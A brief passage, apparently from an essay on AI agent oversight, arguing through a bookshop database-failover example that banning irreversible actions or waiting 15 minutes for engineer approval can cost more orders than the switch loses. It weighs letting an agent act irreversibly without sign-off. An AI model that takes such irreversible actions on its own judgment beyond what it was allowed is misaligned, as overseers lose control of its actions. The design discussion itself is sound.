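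A ban on irreversible actions can also make an outage worse. Suppose the bookshop's main database fails and the standby is five seconds behind. Switching to it permanently loses those five seconds of data, which is about two orders at 20 orders a minute. If the agent has to wait 15 minutes for an engineer to approve the switch, the shop may lose 300 orders. The engineers could allow the switch whenever the standby is less than ten seconds behind, but that would be another hand-written rule.
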